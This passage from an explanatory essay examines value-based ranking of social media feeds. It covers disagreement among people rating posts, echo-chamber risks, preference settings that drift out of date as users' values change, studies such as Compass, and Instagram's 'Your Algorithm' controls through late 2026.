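A weight on caring is useful only if the system and the user agree about which posts express it. In *Whose Values?*, everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for all people, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. On a scale from 0 to 6, one person's rating typically differed from the average of the others' ratings by 1.6 points for humility and caring, and by 0.7 for wealth. The difference may be smaller for wealth partly because few posts express it at all, and people easily agree to give the rest a zero.

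The disagreement affects the ranking of a feed less than the rating of a single post. People recognised feeds ranked by caring almost 90 per cent of the time, although caring was among the values they disagreed about most. With 270 posts to choose from, the top twenty will mostly be clear cases, and a few odd choices won't hide the pattern. GPT-4o's scores were also slightly closer to the average rating than a typical person's.

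Personalised labels could reduce the remaining errors. The calibration questions in *Whose Values?* change the scores for humility more than those for any other value, but none of the questions is about humility. The model therefore has to infer how Ruth sees humility from other raters who answered as she did. If she disagrees with them about humility, her feed will rank posts by their reading instead of hers.

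### Echo chambers

Values are related to politics, so a feed ranked by values could also become one-sided. If Ruth's grandfather raises tradition and security, he will probably see more conservative posts without asking for them. Kolluri and colleagues warn of a "values-based filter bubble", in which people amplify only what fits their ideology. They add that engagement ranking already creates such bubbles and gives users no controls for leaving them.

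Kim and colleagues found some evidence against this worry. Their participants' feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, and several participants deliberately placed opposing sources side by side. But the researchers had supplied a balanced set of fifteen posts, and the participants were designing for someone else. Milli and colleagues ran a more realistic test by ranking posts from people's own feeds, and only attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, so some one-sidedness seems likely.

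It is less clear how much harm this would do. Nyhan and colleagues found no effect on attitudes when people saw fewer like-minded posts, but a value-ranked feed might show people more of them. As a precaution, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far users can move the amount of a value in their feed from what is typical in the population. The limit would most affect people with unusual values, fitting them partly to a profile of everyone else.

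### Settings that outlast the user's values

Suppose Ruth sets her sliders at twenty-six and forgets about them. If she cares more about tradition by forty, as the German panels suggest, her feed will still follow the old weights. A fixed setting could tie her to her earlier values, much as an embedding ties people to their past clicks.

People forget to update the preferences they give a feed. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, gave fifteen people a browser extension that let them describe what they wanted to see more or less of on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. For eight of them, the extension also asked short questions during browsing and suggested new preferences based on what they watched. Over ten days, these eight refined their preferences an average of 11.5 times each. The other seven, who had to remember to do it themselves, made about one refinement between them.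 By the end, the prompted group wanted to see 49 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20 per cent for the other group.

The groups are tiny, and ten days is too short for anyone's values to change much. People in the prompted group were probably working out what they wanted, mostly by naming topics. Barua and colleagues note that few participants described broader aims, such as watching less compulsively.

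Regular prompts also weaken the main protection that a fixed setting offers. If Ruth's sliders stay where she put them in January, the feed can't raise the weight on tradition just because she starts watching more family videos. But if the system suggests a new weight every time her viewing changes, the feed could gradually change both her viewing and her stated values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prefer to let users revisit their settings when they choose, perhaps with a button for marking a post that "aligns with my values". A yearly reminder showing Ruth her old and current settings side by side would let her see any drift and decide whether she welcomed it.

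Nobody has yet tested whether a value-ranked feed strengthens the values it is set to show. Participants in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study and in the Alexandria experiment used the systems for a single session. If seeing more posts about tradition made Ruth care more about tradition, she might raise the slider again. The system would then be changing her values with her consent, although it was designed to follow them.

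### Controls on large platforms by late 2026

Instagram's main control, Your Algorithm, lets users choose topics rather than values. In June 2026, Instagram extended it to the main feed, letting people choose topics based on their activity in the app (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Users can add or remove interests for the main feed, short videos and the Explore page (Ziyauddin, 2026, *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'*), but they can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). Later in June, Instagram was testing shortcuts for adjusting topics while browsing (Mangalam, 2026, *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations*), which might make users less likely to forget the feature.

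With such a control, Ruth could remove posts about parenting and keep posts about hens. But she couldn't ask for fewer posts that praise obedience, whatever their topic, so she would probably still see a hen-keeper who talks about a wife's duties while cleaning the coop. X lets people mute words, and the smaller network Bluesky lets them subscribe to feeds that other people have designed. Barua and colleagues note, though, that only a small fraction of users on such platforms build a feed.

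In December 2026, Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes this as the first part of Meta's settlement over the harms of social media.
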